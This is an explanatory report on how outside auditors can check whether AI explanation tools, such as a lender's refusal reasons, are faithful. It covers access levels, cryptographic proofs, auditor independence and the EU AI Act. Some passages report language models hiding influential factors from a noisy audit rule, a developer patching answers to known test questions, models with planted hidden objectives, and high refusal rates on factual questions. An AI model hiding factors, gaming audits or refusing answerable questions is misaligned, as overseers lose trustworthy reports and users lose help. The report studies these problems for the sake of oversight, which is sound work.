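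An auditor who distrusts the lender can also ignore the explanation and test the suspicion directly, by submitting the applicant's application with different postcodes and seeing whether the decision changes. Detecting an effect that appears in 1 per cent of such pairs takes about 300 pairs, while measuring an anchor's accuracy to within 1 percentage point takes about 18,000 queries. *XAudit* recommends the direct test when the provider is likely to lie. This test is the strongest argument for free queries, and an auditor with this access seems to have little reason to start with anything else.

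If queries are limited, the auditor has to choose which factors to test. If it tests only those that the explanation names, a lender could keep the postcode from being tested by leaving it off the list. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for language models that report how much each factor influenced an answer. The auditor replaces one factor at a time, measures how often the answer changes, and penalises the model for the squared difference between its report and the measurement. Each measurement uses only a few queries, so it is noisy, and even an honest report incurs a penalty. If the auditor mostly checks the factors that the model reports as important, the model therefore does best by reporting nothing.

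The auditor can fix this by choosing some of the factors to check without looking at the report. Suppose the auditor can make three checks per letter, the lender uses 20 factors, and 30 per cent of the checks go to factors picked at random. An unlisted postcode then has a 4.5 per cent chance of being checked in each letter, and about a 1 per cent chance of escaping every check over 100 letters. Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on five commercial language models, which were told the payoffs. The models almost always hid factors under the first rule and reported them truthfully when the checks didn't depend on the report. The experiment didn't test lenders, but a lender has more obvious reasons to hide a factor than a language model does.

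Changing one factor at a time misses effects that depend on combinations. The postcode might matter only for people who have recently moved, or the lender's branch might act as a proxy for it, so that changing the postcode alone has no effect. Testing every combination of 20 factors, even with just two values each, would take over a million queries.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the system under audit and carries less risk than deeper access. That seems right for the postcode question, as long as the lender connects the auditor to the right model. The auditor can partly check this by resubmitting old applications and comparing the results with the original decision letters. Queries are much less useful for checking explanations of what happens inside a model. An auditor could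 ask Claude many questions without learning whether a description of its activations was accurate.

### Access to the model itself

With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's parameters and internal activity. If the lender uses a weighted sum or a short decision tree, the auditor can look for the postcode in it directly. With a larger model, the auditor can recompute explanations that depend on gradients, run the randomisation test, or feed activations to the tools that turn them into text. None of these checks is possible with queries alone. Grey-box access falls between the two levels and lets the auditor see some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next word.

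Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to do more than query a model. They point out that queries can reveal a fault but can't show that there isn't one, because nobody can try every input. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

Casper and colleagues illustrate what internal access adds with the example of sycophancy, a language model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. An auditor may suspect that a model changes its answers depending on whether the user is conservative or liberal. Queries can rule this out only for the conversations tested. If a classifier trained on the model's activations can't tell conservative and liberal users apart, that is better evidence that the model won't treat them differently. An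 auditor could run the same test with postcodes. A classifier's failure isn't conclusive, since a better one might succeed, and Casper and colleagues describe such methods as imperfect and still under study.

The practical benefit of white-box access is less clear than the theoretical one. In the 2025 auditing game, the one human team that failed to find the hidden objective was limited to querying the model, but in AuditBench the most successful tools only wrote prompts. An auditor with white-box access can use every tool, including those that don't need it, so the access makes an audit worse only if the auditor wastes time on poor tools.

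An auditor with white-box access can also see how complicated the model is. According to the results of Günther and colleagues, this complexity determines whether the applicant can learn anything from her list, even if the lender computed it perfectly. They suggest also telling recipients how stable the model is, because explanations can then become informative. A lender could report the model's stability itself, but an auditor who has seen the model could confirm it.

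The auditor still has to decide what counts as a faithful explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that the same explanation can be faithful by one accepted criterion and unfaithful by another. The criteria differ in how they interpret the explanation, which comparisons they use to test it, and how they combine the results. If a lender rejects an applicant and gives "low income" as the reason, that might mean that a higher income would have changed the decision, or that income lowered her score relative to the average applicant. One can be true when the other is false, and the parameters don't show which one the lender meant.

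An auditor also can't learn from the parameters who applies for loans. Bressan and colleagues prove that even for someone who knows the model completely, it can be impossible to learn the average decision in every region, because the averages depend on an unknown population. SHAP similarly depends on a population, so the auditor needs the lender's reference population to reproduce the applicant's list exactly.

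### Training data, records and time

Outside-the-box access, a term from Casper and colleagues, covers information about how a developer built, tested and deployed a system, including code, training data, documentation and internal test results. An auditor can use these records to answer the questions about honest use that can't be answered from the model, including whether the lender chose its method before or after seeing the results. Complete records also show how many tests a developer ran before publishing a favourable result.

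Training data help the auditor confirm causes, as they did for Anthropic with the Russian reply. If the lender trained its model on its staff's past decisions, the auditor could check whether those staff had refused people from certain areas more often. Code and documentation save the auditor a lot of time. Casper and colleagues note that developers may spend weeks or months finding the right settings for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), and an auditor without access to those settings would have to find them again.

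*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to the model, information and time as three separate dimensions. The paper is about tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, but the same distinctions apply to explanation tools. Its lowest level combines queries with basic information. The middle level adds some access to the model's internals and a description of the developer's tests, and the highest gives full access to the model and complete test reports.

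Outside evaluators usually get access closer to the lowest level. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, received a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement has some value, but an auditor of an explanation tool couldn't tell from it whether the developer had run one test or ten. A week may also be too short to design a new test of a tool the auditor has never used.

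Records can also be incomplete or false. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of frontier AI companies, and consider the top two not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and only at the highest could they rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. If the lender retrains its model every week, an audit of the model's explanations might be out of date before the report is finished.

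### Giving access without leaking the model

Developers are right to worry about giving auditors access, because someone who copies a model's parameters can use the model without paying for it or remove its safeguards. Even partial access can reveal a lot. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders worked out details of a language model's size and design from the probabilities it assigned to words.

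Auditors could work remotely through an interface that runs their tests on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access if the auditor can run any analysis but can't copy the parameters. In one version, the auditor writes tests using a mock model and mock data, then submits them to run on the real system. Such an interface is hard to design because some results could let someone reconstruct the model. The products of parameters and activations carry this risk, while a small sample of the parameters may be harmless to share. Developers would therefore need a way to object to requests, and someone else would need to rule on their objections.

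Alternatively, auditors can work in a secure room on the developer's premises. This costs more and requires travel, but it allows more flexible work with less risk of a leak. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does something similar, sending over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear sites. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Temporary accounts and logs of every file an auditor opens would further reduce the risk of a leak.

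Financial auditors have long worked under confidentiality rules, and a company's own staff may well be the greater risk to its secrets. Casper and colleagues observe that AI companies regularly try to hire researchers from their competitors, who bring what they know with them. For a lender with a modest credit model, secrecy is a weak reason to refuse access altogether, but a good reason to keep the auditor from taking a copy. Whether the lender has to grant access depends largely on a regulator's legal powers.

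None of these arrangements proves that the model in the secure room is the one used to refuse the applicant. The auditor can compare the model's outputs with past decisions, but the applicant sees none of this and has to trust the auditor.

### Cryptographic proof of an explanation

Cryptography can remove some of that need for trust. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, built a system that lets a customer check that her explanation came from the declared model and method, without seeing the model. It uses two tools. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the lender publishes a string of characters that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that a calculation with those hidden parameters was correct and reveals nothing else about them. The procedure has four steps:

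1. The lender publishes a commitment to its parameters. The structure of the model is public, and the settings for LIME are either public or committed too.
2. The applicant submits her data along with a random number. The lender combines it with a secret random number that it committed to earlier, and the result determines which altered copies of her data LIME uses.
3. The lender returns the decision, the explanation and a proof.
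4. The applicant's computer checks the proof against the commitment.

The lender can't keep rerunning LIME until it gets a list it likes, because neither side controls the random numbers. It also can't use one model for the decision and another for the explanation. The proof shows only that the lender's solution for LIME's linear formula is very close to the best possible one, because checking this takes less work than repeating the whole calculation.

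In the experiments, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes, checking it took at most 0.12 seconds, and the proof was at most 13 kilobytes. A lender that sent 10,000 refusals a month would need about 250 hours of computing on a server like the study's, which had 64 processors. A lender could afford that, but the models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees. A variant of LIME that first looks for the nearest point with the opposite decision took almost five minutes per proof. Charnock and colleagues think such tools need to become more efficient before anyone can use them reliably on large-scale computations.

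A valid proof largely settles whether the lender used the explanation method honestly, and the applicant doesn't have to rely on anyone else's word. It doesn't show that the method itself is valid. If LIME explains this model poorly, the proof certifies only that the lender computed the poor explanation correctly. The proof also can't show that the lender's data about the applicant were accurate. *ExpProof* acknowledges that it gives no protection if someone has corrupted the model itself so that correctly computed explanations look harmless while the decisions are biased.

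To prevent that, the lender would also have to prove how it trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) does this for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. It proves that the committed model came from running the declared training procedure on a committed dataset, which would rule out a secret extra step. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends proofs of training to large language models and lets an auditor confirm that hidden parameters achieve a stated result on public text. However, a model trained exactly as declared can still learn to penalise postcodes if past decisions in its training data penalised them. The proof keeps the training data secret, so someone would still have to examine the data to find out.

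## What makes an auditor independent and competent

An auditor who examines the lender's training data has to be able to recognise a problem with postcodes and willing to report it. Expertise won't help if the auditor is afraid of losing the lender's business. An independent auditor who trusts a bad explanation tool will certify a false list of reasons in good faith.

### Five ways to depend on the company

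An auditor's independence depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, who sets the scope, who can publish the results and whose tools the auditor uses. An auditor who is independent of the company in four of these respects can still produce a misleading report because of the fifth.

Choice matters even if every auditor is honest. Take the outside tester from the earlier invented example, who passes 90 per cent of good explanation tools and 15 per cent of bad ones. Suppose the lender can hire three such testers and publish only the report it likes best. If their errors are independent, the chance that a bad tool gets at least one pass is:

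1 − 0.85³ ≈ 0.39

If a company commissions three audits and publishes only a pass, a good tool is almost certain to get at least one. A reader who started at even odds should then be about 72 per cent confident in a tool with a published pass, down from 86 per cent after a single audit, although nobody has lied. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms partly to stop companies from shopping for auditors like this. The terms would need to make the company disclose every audit it commissioned, or readers still wouldn't know about the other two audits.

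Payment is harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee shouldn't depend on the result, but that this isn't enough, because the auditor may still expect future work to depend on it. In other industries, a client typically becomes a threat to independence when it provides 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's annual fees. There are so few frontier AI companies that a specialist firm would struggle to keep each client below that share. An evaluator that depends on charitable grants is under pressure too, since it needs the developer's permission to test the next model. Many people who know enough to audit these companies also own shares in them, and former employees of a private company can't easily sell theirs. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company and let other members of the team take part if they disclose theirs. That seems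 a reasonable compromise while experts are scarce, but it leaves people with a stake in the result doing some of the technical work.

The company can also get a favourable report by asking a narrow question. If the lender hires someone to confirm that its software computed the SHAP values correctly, the auditor may truthfully say yes and never ask whether SHAP suits the model. A developer might similarly offer its best-behaved model for inspection while running riskier ones elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures and widen the scope if they find a problem. Ojewale and colleagues interviewed one practitioner who described a company unduly restricting an audit's scope and another who described a company blocking publication of the results.

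Publishing an audit creates a conflict, because some of what the auditor sees should stay secret. In one such case, METR read an unredacted version of an Anthropic safety document and said publicly whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. Readers still had to trust METR's judgment, but METR had less reason than Anthropic to hide an embarrassing paragraph. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in a draft audit, as long as the auditor records the company's objections and how the audit dealt with them.

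The last kind of dependence is reliance on the developer's tools. A university team with its own funding, full access and freedom to run the audit as it chooses might still audit Claude using Anthropic's activation-to-text tool. If the tool misses a certain kind of cause, Anthropic and the university will both miss it, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The team could reduce this risk by first trying the tool on models with planted behaviours, and by using at least one method that Anthropic didn't build. But it may not be able to inspect the alternatives. Proprietary tools made up 42 per cent of the explainability tools that Ojewale and colleagues found, compared with 22 per cent of audit tools overall. Some of their interviewees preferred to build their own tools, partly because this gave their findings more weight.

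### When a rival does the testing

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with harmful requests. OpenAI reported that in one test of factual accuracy, Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes.

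A rival developer has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. It isn't a third party in the sense used here, because it gains if the other company looks bad. Its praise is therefore more believable than its criticism, while the reverse is true of a developer's report on itself. This makes Anthropic's favorable evaluation of OpenAI's o3 fairly convincing.

Unlike one-way testing, mutual testing also carries the risk that both companies will go easy on each other, because each knows the other will publish too. Both also benefit if the public thinks the industry is checking itself. Each company used tests it had developed while working on its own models, which may have made the other's models look worse for reasons unrelated to safety. Because the companies tested each other's models through the interfaces that customers use, neither could have checked the other's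 account of what happens inside a model.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

There is little direct evidence on how these arrangements affect AI audits, but a good experiment has been done on factories. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that the plant hires and pays. The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

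Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
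2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per audit.
3. They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

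At the old prices, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000.

To check the old system's accuracy, the researchers had the colleges repeat measurements at some of those plants too. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Suspiciously, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

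Under the new system, false reports of this kind fell by about 80 per cent. But auditors still reported 39 per cent of particle readings as just under the limit, while the colleges found only 14 per cent in that range. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more violations at the plants with the new rules. The improvement therefore can't have come only from the new system attracting firms that were already more honest.

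The plants also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests this pay helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised that change separately. They also think some of the changes would fail alone. Central payment, for example, would do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor.

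### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that the same firms, with the same qualifications and equipment, reported differently when their incentives changed. Certification and limits on repeat audits were already in force but hadn't prevented widespread false reporting. This is evidence against relying mainly on accreditation to make AI audits trustworthy.

Repeat measurements would be a good way to check whether a lender used its explanation method honestly. If an auditor says that SHAP ranked income first for the woman's application, a second auditor with the same model, data and settings should get almost the same ranking. The second auditor could also resubmit the pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. The auditor's judgement of whether the method is valid is much harder to check. A factory chimney emits a measurable amount of dust, but two competent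 auditors could use different tests of faithfulness and reach opposite verdicts without either being careless. Paying them for agreeing would push them towards whichever test most auditors already use.

Duflo and colleagues mention that, in theory, whoever hires an auditor could secretly change something and see whether the auditor reports it. They used repeat measurements instead, because pollution varies by itself. Secret changes may be more practical for AI, because researchers already know how to train a model to have a hidden behaviour. A regulator could secretly include such a model among an auditor's ordinary assignments and adjust the auditor's pay or accreditation according to whether the report mentions the behaviour. This would mostly test whether the auditor can find planted faults, which may be easier to find than natural ones.

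Random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations worldwide employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. Assigning these people at random might send a biosecurity specialist to assess a sparse autoencoder. A regulator could probably assemble a larger pool of auditors for a lender's credit model, because that kind of statistical model is more familiar.

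Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that regularly used its enforcement powers. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. An accurate audit of the lender's refusal letters might change nothing if nobody could make the lender correct them.

### New York's bias audits

New York City requires independent audits of hiring software but leaves most of the arrangements to employers. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that uses such software to screen candidates needs a bias audit from within the past year. It must publish a summary and notify candidates that it uses the software. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

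impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If the software selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75.

The city's rules exclude auditors who helped to develop or distribute the software, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability. Nor does it have to check any reasons the software gives for rejecting someone, so an employer could pass with software whose explanations are invented.

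The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and in practice employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider can't tell whether the employers without reports broke the law, because some may not use such software, or may use it in a way the law doesn't cover. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

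The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Like the engineering colleges in Gujarat, the Comptroller rechecked earlier work and found a large gap, although "potential" cases are weaker evidence than measurements of dust. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work well, since a rejected candidate, like the loan applicant, has little way of knowing that anything went wrong.

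### An outside test of credit explanation tools

Outside researchers have already tested explanation tools on the lender's problem. FinRegLab, a non-profit research group in the United States, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University on *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). They examined tools from seven companies, including Zest AI, Fiddler and H2O.ai, alongside open-source methods. They built credit models of different complexity from credit-bureau data and used each tool to explain them. One task was to find the main reasons for refusing an applicant, which American lenders must include in refusal notices.

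The researchers assessed whether the tools identified features that drove the models' predictions, whether different tools agreed, and whether the results were useful for the task. Some tools reliably identified such features, even for complex models. No single tool was best at everything, and the results depended on which tool the user chose and how carefully they applied it. This is more encouraging than CHIVE's result, but the tasks were very different. A credit model takes a fixed list of features, and a researcher can change any of them and rerun the model.

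The study was independent in an important respect, because researchers rather than vendors chose the data, baseline models and measures. But vendors took part voluntarily, so a company that doubted its own tool could stay away, and the results may make the market as a whole look better than it is. The study also tested methods on research models, so it can't show whether a particular lender uses a good tool honestly. A regulator could require vendors to take part in such a study and then check individual lenders separately, which would be cheaper than asking every lender's auditor to evaluate SHAP from scratch.

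### What an auditor has to know

An auditor of explanation tools needs to know some statistics, how the tools fail, and enough about lending to notice that a branch code might stand in for a postcode. Few people know all three. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, based on interviews with the heads of assurance firms, describes a split between people who know how to conduct an audit and people who know how AI systems fail. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says clients can't tell which firms can do the work.

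There is also little agreement about what an audit should involve. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of another evaluation company, told Fathom that she always has to help the client define a good result because no clear standards exist. This helps her understand the client's situation, but it also threatens her independence, because the client helps set the standard it is judged by. NTIA recommends that auditors at least disclose their scope and methods when no agreed standard exists. Disclosure would let a reader notice that a lender's auditor had never tested the postcode.

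Software only partly makes up for missing expertise. Most of the 390 tools that Ojewale and colleagues collected help people set standards or measure performance, and only two help auditors communicate their results. The team found none for cleaning and organising data, although one government auditor said working out what the tables and columns meant took 90 per cent of the time. Some of the tools are also doubtful. SHAP was the most popular tool for analysing AI performance the team found on the code-sharing site GitHub, and official guidance often suggests tools like it. Yet research shows that people easily misuse its values. The same government auditor pointed out that changing a model's inputs can produce combinations that no real person would have. An auditor who didn't know this might test the lender's model on an 18-year-old with 30 years of credit history.

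*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a full audit procedure. The auditor interviews everyone from executives to the people affected by the system, and collects data, code and documents. The auditor then grades each stage of development from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate sets of grades for how the team worked and what it produced. Finally, the auditor gives the whole system one of four ratings, the lowest of which means that the auditor didn't get enough access to judge. At the lender, an auditor might well learn from such interviews that staff had tried four explanation methods and kept the one they liked.

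The team tried the procedure on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing-allocation tool at a public agency, interviewing 11 people in all. They found, for example, that the company had built its tool without properly consulting the intended users. A colleague of those users described it as "building something that no one was asking for". But the researchers collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system. By their own scale, an actual audit with so little access might deserve only the lowest rating. The two outside experts they consulted, both from large financial companies, expected the procedure to be usable, but neither had used it. So the evidence for the procedure comes mostly from the people who designed it, a weakness shared by most evaluations of explanation tools.

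Kim and colleagues also use "third party" loosely, to mean anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Even the lender's own compliance department would qualify.

### Accreditation and oversight

Accreditation would give the lender's customers some assurance that an auditor is competent. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with extra endorsements for specialities such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Explanation tools aren't among the specialities they list, so an accredited auditor might know very little about them. An exam could include an auditing game and test whether candidates recognise misleading results from an explanation tool.

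Someone also has to check the auditors after they qualify. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body like the one that oversees auditors of public companies in the United States, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. It would set standards, inspect audits, and fine or disqualify auditors. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access, which is close to what the colleges did in Gujarat. Many of its board members would come from outside both industries, to keep AI companies or auditors from taking control of it. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that people will always suspect bias when the audited company pays, and that accreditors exist to make auditors follow the rules. But Gujarat's regulator could already disqualify auditors, and this deterred few of them until someone began repeating their measurements.

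### Protecting auditors

A company that wants to hide an independent auditor's findings may have better lawyers than the auditor. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with Ad Observer, a tool that let users donate data. Facebook first suggested that a privacy order from a US regulator required this, but withdrew the claim when the regulator called it inaccurate. Ojewale and colleagues describe journalists and researchers who fear prosecution under an American anti-hacking law for breaking a website's terms of service. The consumer group that collects refusal letters would run less risk because applicants can hand over their own letters, but it might face a similar threat if it submitted invented applications to the lender's website.

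Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a 2024 workshop where speakers called for legal protection, or a "safe harbour", for people who test AI systems in good faith. Software security researchers already have some protection. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that the law should explicitly extend it to tests for non-security problems such as bias and discrimination. That would cover someone testing whether a lender penalises applicants for their postcodes.

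Auditors who work under contract worry instead about lawsuits. People harmed by a system might sue the auditor who approved it, and a company might sue an auditor who criticised its system. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors will refuse the riskiest jobs, where people most need them. They favour limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, because blanket immunity could leave nobody liable for the harm. One organisation told NTIA that auditors who can be held liable should stick as closely as possible to yes-or-no questions. That approach suits checking whether a lender ran SHAP with particular settings but not judging whether the explanation is faithful, so the threat of lawsuits might steer auditors away from the more important question.

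### How much assurance to buy

Not every system justifies a lengthy audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier AI companies, so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Typical length | Access | Should catch | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions, some internal documents | Obvious gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment |
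| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Part of the models' internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Carelessness and cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, training data and decisions | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Tampered monitoring, collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks and surprise inspections as well | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

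Under this scheme, an AAL-1 auditor couldn't reliably tell whether a developer had run ten tests of its explanation tool and published only the best, but an AAL-2 auditor could if they sampled the right records. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the top two levels. In January 2026 they thought companies could already manage AAL-1 and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year.

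The rules on independence tighten as the level rises. At AAL-1, auditors only have to disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they also need several sources of income and a waiting period when they move between auditor and company. Somebody other than the audited company has to pay only at AAL-3. That requirement may start too late, since the false reports in Gujarat came from routine audits that the plants bought themselves. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to make progress on other ways of paying by the end of 2026, and suggest that the money could come from insurers, business customers or a fund run by a regulator.

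A lender with one credit model wouldn't spend $300,000 on checking its refusal letters, or need to. An auditor could answer most of the applicant's questions with several hundred pairs of applications, a rerun of the explanation software and a few days with the lender's records. If a regulator chose the auditor and paid it from a levy on lenders, even this small audit would be more independent than Brundage and colleagues require an AAL-2 audit of a frontier company to be.

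## Who checks explanations under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. A lender in the European Union will therefore have to use a model that meets requirements on documentation, transparency and human oversight. For most kinds of high-risk system, the company that must meet these requirements also decides whether it has met them, although regulators can inspect its work afterwards.

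Most duties fall on the **provider**, the party that develops a system or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The **deployer** is the party that uses the system. A lender that builds a credit model for its own use is both. If the lender buys the model, the vendor is normally the provider and the lender is only the deployer. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed several of these rules in July 2026 and postponed others. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text of the Act with those changes.

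### What the Act requires

| Article | Who owes the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Technical documentation showing that the system complies |
| 13 | Provider | A system whose output deployers can interpret, with instructions for use |
| 14 | Provider | A system that people can oversee effectively |
| 86 | Deployer | An explanation for a person whom a decision significantly affects |

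Article 13 doesn't require an explanation tool. The instructions for use must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available. They must also be able to override the system and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated output. A provider could meet these requirements with an explanation tool, or with a model simple enough for staff to interpret without one.

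None of these articles sets a required level of faithfulness for explanations. Article 15 requires providers to declare a system's accuracy and the metrics they used, but a vendor could declare how well its model predicts repayment without saying how often the reasons in the refusal letters are true. The instructions must be "correct", so a vendor that knew its tool left out postcodes couldn't properly describe the list as complete, but a vendor that had never tested the tool wouldn't know about the omission.

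The technical documentation would be much more useful to someone checking an explanation. According to Osborne Clarke's text, Annex IV requires the provider to describe the system's general logic, its main design choices, any third-party tools, and why its performance metrics are appropriate. The provider must also assess the technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. The documentation must include test logs and "all test reports", dated and signed by the people responsible. These reports cover tests of compliance with the Act's other requirements as well as tests of accuracy, so they plausibly include tests of an explanation tool. If so, a provider that ran ten tests and advertised only the best one would have to keep all ten in a file that regulators can see but the public can't.

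Articles 13 and 14 help the lender's staff rather than the applicant. Article 86 gives her a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. A refused loan might well have such effects. The lender must give her the explanation even if it bought the model and can't produce one without the vendor's help.

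Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. The Austrian phone customer relied on data protection law, which covers decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 should matter more when an employee who can see the model's score makes the final decision. In either case, the company doesn't have to test the explanation before sending it.

### No certificate for the tool

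Under the Act, a provider or an outside body assesses a high-risk system as a whole, including any explanation tool in it. The system gets the CE marking, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements. The tool doesn't get its own marking, so a vendor can't truthfully advertise its explanation software as "certified under the AI Act". In July 2026, the EU added a list of the types of system that outside bodies can apply to assess. The list has codes for systems that process structured data, text or images, but none for explanation tools. Different providers could therefore build the same tool into their systems, assess it separately and reach different conclusions.

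A provider needs information from the supplier to assess a tool it bought. Article 25(4) requires them to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Since the July amendments, a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A firm that sells explanation software to the lender's vendor therefore can't refuse all questions about it. But the article doesn't list the documents the supplier must hand over, so an agreement might cover the tests the tool passed and leave out those it failed.

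The article exempts third parties that make tools available to the public under a free and open-source licence. LIME and SHAP are open source, so a provider that uses them can read the code but has no right to help from the people who wrote it. The exemption seems reasonable, because volunteers would probably stop publishing software if every bank could demand a contract from them. But the provider would have to rely on published research and its own tests to judge whether SHAP suits its model.

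The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. This could affect the newer activation-to-text tools, because each contains two adapted copies of a language model. The Act's text leaves unclear whether those copies still count as general-purpose models. If they do, someone who releases them openly might need an agreement with any provider that builds them into a high-risk system.

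A lender could also use a general chatbot to judge loan applications. This new purpose would make the chatbot a high-risk system and the lender its provider, with all the duties that entails. The original provider would have to supply documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give the lender targeted access for testing, unless it had clearly stated that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Many companies will presumably do so, and a lender that ignored the statement would have to explain a model it could barely inspect.

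### When the duties begin

The EU AI Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, which include credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices.

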